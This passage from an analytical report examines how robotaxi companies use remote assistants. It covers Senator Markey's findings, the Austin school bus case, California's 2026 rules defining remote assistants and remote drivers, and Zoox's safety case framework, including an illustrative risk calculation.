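- Every company refused to disclose how often remote staff help its cars.
- Only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of remote assistants without a US driving licence.
- Communication delays vary from company to company, without a common standard.
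- Every company claims that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school bus case casts doubt on this.

The last finding is well supported, at least for Waymo. Zoox's cars were not involved, and the NTSB's evidence does not show how they would respond to the same answer. But Zoox has not published a test that could distinguish its design from Waymo's.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey then asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The first two questions fit the case poorly because the agent was in Michigan. The NTSB had disclosed this four weeks earlier, but the senator's discussion of the case doesn't mention it.

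An agent who works in Michigan very probably holds a US licence. The question was whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals, not what Texas law required, and anyone who could see the picture clearly and knew what a stop arm looks like could have answered it. Licensing exams test what drivers should do at a stopped school bus. That knowledge matters for other questions, but it would not have corrected this mistake if the agent misread the picture.

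Delay is also an unlikely explanation. At Waymo's median delay for US centres, the picture would still have shown the stop arms if they had been out for half a second. Waymo has not published its worst-case delay, so a faulty connection remains possible, but such a fault would have little to do with the distance to Manila.

The senator's concerns about overseas staff still have some basis. An agent who learned to drive under different rules may misread an American sign, and foreign laws may complicate security checks. But the Austin case is not evidence for these concerns. If anything, it suggests that moving all the agents to the United States would not fix the more serious problem, which is that an agent can give a confident wrong answer and the car will accept it.

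The finding on delay has a similar weakness. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Markey's office says this range "exposes serious risks", but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

Several companies said their cars would pull over if a lost connection kept them from reaching an assistant in time. Markey's office makes a better point when it replies that this assumes a car can always reach a safe place without help. The cars that blocked streets in San Francisco support that objection.

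Markey's office also disputed the argument in Waymo's February letter that network infrastructure matters more than distance, pointing out that the delay to the company's overseas staff is two-thirds longer than the delay to its US staff.

On the day he published the findings, Markey asked NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants. He also said he was working on a bill to set standards for the assistants' location and qualifications, communication delays and reporting. NHTSA has since required remote staff to work in the United States, but only at Zoox.

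### California's new definitions

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). The rules replace the category of "remote operator", which had covered both people who could only advise a car and people who could drive it.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a remote assistant as someone who provides "information or advice" and a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time. Companies had complained that earlier versions did not match industry standards, and the department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it changed both definitions to align them with J3016.

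The alignment brings J3016's unclear boundary between the two jobs into state law. But the label now has practical consequences, because the two jobs carry different requirements:

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit for each person | No | Yes |
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence, held for the previous three years |
| Clean driving record | Not required | Limits on violations, at-fault injury crashes and drink- or drug-driving convictions |
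| Training and certification for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to immobilise the car | Yes | Yes |

These duties are in the article on testing, while the definitions also cover commercial deployment.

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft with its deletions still visible, includes a discarded rule that would have required a state permit for each remote assistant too. The department also removed wording about an assistant's "command" to achieve a minimal risk condition. In the adopted definition, the assistant "alerts" the ADS instead, which leaves the ADS more room to decide.

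The detailed duties suggest otherwise. A remote assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, without the car performing any functions in autonomous mode. This is a strong form of the sixth of the eight powers described earlier. If the car could reject a stop command, the assistant would lack the ability the rule requires. Rescuers had asked for much the same thing in 2023, when they told Cruise's staff to make sure the car would not move.

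The assistant must also be able to follow first responders' instructions, let an emergency official move a car that has an override system, or cause the car to move as the official directs. The January draft shows that the department replaced "and" with "or", which probably lets a company choose how to get its car out of the way. Waymo can let a firefighter drive, as it let the officer do in Austin. Zoox's robotaxi has no driver's seat, so a member of staff would presumably need to move it.

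That could make Zoox's field workers remote drivers under Californian law, as well as under J3016, when they move robotaxis manually in what the company calls Rovebot operation. Explaining another definition, the California DMV also describes manual intervention in a vehicle without driving controls as support from "a remote driver". Waymo's 2 mph tool raises the same issue, since the remote driver definition makes no exception for low speeds.

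Zoox's citation of section 227.38(f) of California's rules can now mislead readers. In the adopted text, section 227.38 sets the requirements for remote drivers and ends at subsection (d). Justia's *California Code of Regulations* (2024) shows that, under the old numbering, the section covered permits for driverless testing. Zoox was therefore probably citing the old section, and the citation is not an admission that its tacticians drive.

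### What California requires companies to reveal

The licence rule is looser than the one Markey wants. An assistant must hold "a valid driver's license", and the company must record where it was issued, but the section on remote assistants does not require a US licence. Waymo's agents in the Philippines could arguably qualify with their local licences.

A company seeking to run driverless cars must tell the state the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. The state sets no limit on the delay. The company must also explain what triggers a request, how long responses take and what the assistant sees. The maximum delay is one of the figures Waymo did not give Markey. Officials would receive that figure in the company's description of its safety case, but the provisions on remote operations do not themselves require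 its publication.

A company must also explain how it decides how many assistants need to be available. That explanation would have been useful before the December power cut. The rule sets no ratio of assistants to cars, and a formula that is sensible for an ordinary afternoon could still fail when hundreds of traffic lights go out.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026), the emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026 and require a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. The California DMV's January draft required staff who understand the car's situation to answer within 30 seconds, and gave companies two minutes after an official's message to direct their fleets away from an area. In December, one city dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo, mostly on hold.

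The section on remote assistants does not require cars to check the assistants' answers or reject false ones. The agent in Novi could have met all of the section's training and licensing requirements and still answered "No". The rules usefully make it easier for officials to find out who assists the cars and under what conditions, but they leave checking the answers to each company.

### A Zoox robotaxi in the smoke

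The incident that led Zoox to recall its 105 robotaxis also involved a tactician. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, which emergency crews had not yet marked off with cones. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the robotaxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed "under a teleguidance tactician's guidance". Firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

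The tactician's guidance helped the robotaxi get out, much as the agent's directions helped the Waymo car in Santa Monica reach the kerb. But the robotaxi had entered the scene while still operating under the exemption that prohibited driving in heavy smoke and required an attentive assistant, ready to stop each vehicle. The chronology attributes the hard braking to the vehicle and does not mention a tactician ordering it to stop. The smoke may have appeared too late for anyone to react, or nobody may have been looking at that robotaxi's cameras.

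### How Zoox counts a tactician's mistake

In August, seven weeks after the fire, Zoox published its safety case framework, the method it uses to decide whether its robotaxis are safe enough to run. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* reprints the company's description of it.

Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive for each collision, each injury and each death. The estimate combines the risk from the driving software, the vehicle's hardware, and operations, which include TeleGuidance. Zoox can release a safety-relevant change to any of the three only if the combined estimate meets its targets. A new button on a tactician's screen could therefore require the same check as a new version of the driving software.

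Zoox first looks for ways TeleGuidance's tools and procedures could cause harm, using experience from its operations and structured hazard analysis, a systematic review of possible failures. It then designs the tactician's screen around the risks it finds and tests tacticians on the same scenarios. Finally, it estimates the risks from human error and tool malfunction and includes both in its total risk estimate.

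Zoox has not published the numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the sum. Suppose a robotaxi receives help every 20 miles, tacticians answer wrongly once in a thousand times, and one wrong answer in 500 leads to an injury. Their mistakes would then cause one injury every 10 million miles. The rates add up as follows:

| Source of risk | Miles per injury | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|
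| Driving software | 1 million | 1.0 |
| Vehicle hardware | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Tactician mistakes | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Total | About 830,000 | 1.2 |

In this example, tacticians' mistakes add little to the total injury rate. But if they made ten times as many, the rate would rise to 2.1 injuries per million miles, or about one every 480,000 miles. Tool failures would also add to it, for instance if a frozen screen led a tactician to approve a turn into a lane that was no longer clear.

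The one-in-500 figure reflects the robotaxi's ability to reject guidance. It would be much lower for a vehicle that rejects most false answers than for one that accepts them, even if their tacticians were equally careless. If the vehicle rejected every dangerous answer, tactician error would add nothing to the risk of a crash. By including that error in its total, Zoox accepts that a robotaxi could act on some mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with its assurance to Markey that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "presents a safety risk", and with the AVSC's view that remote assistance is not safety-critical.

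Zoox's approach is more convincing than either of those positions. A company that assumes its cars will catch every bad answer has little reason to measure how often its staff give one. But outsiders can't check the result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than a human driver without defining "significantly" or giving its fleet's current figure. The description also gives no error rate for tacticians. As Axios remarked, the framework reflects Zoox's own assumptions and is not an independent certification.

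Zoox probably has enough data to measure some of these quantities well. Its system design chief, Qi Hommes, told Axios that the company had driven 3 million miles and was now quite confident in its predictions. At the invented rate of one answer every 20 miles, tacticians would have given 150,000 answers, of which 150, or one in 1,000, would be wrong. That is a reasonable sample for estimating how often they make mistakes. But if one mistake in 500 causes an injury, Zoox would expect fewer than one injury from all 150, so it would have to rely on simulation and judgment for the most important step, estimating how often mistakes cause injuries.

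The calculation also depends on what Zoox counts as harm. The Waymo car that passed the school bus hit nobody, so an identical event would not count as a collision, an injury or a death. Zoox's separate collision checker, which has its own perception software and can intervene against the main system's planned path, might not do so in this case, because the lane was open. Zoox says it also tracks near misses and breaches of the rules of the road, and that these measures form part of its clearance process. They would cover a wrong answer about a stop arm, but Zoox does not say in its description how many such breaches it would allow before holding back a software release.
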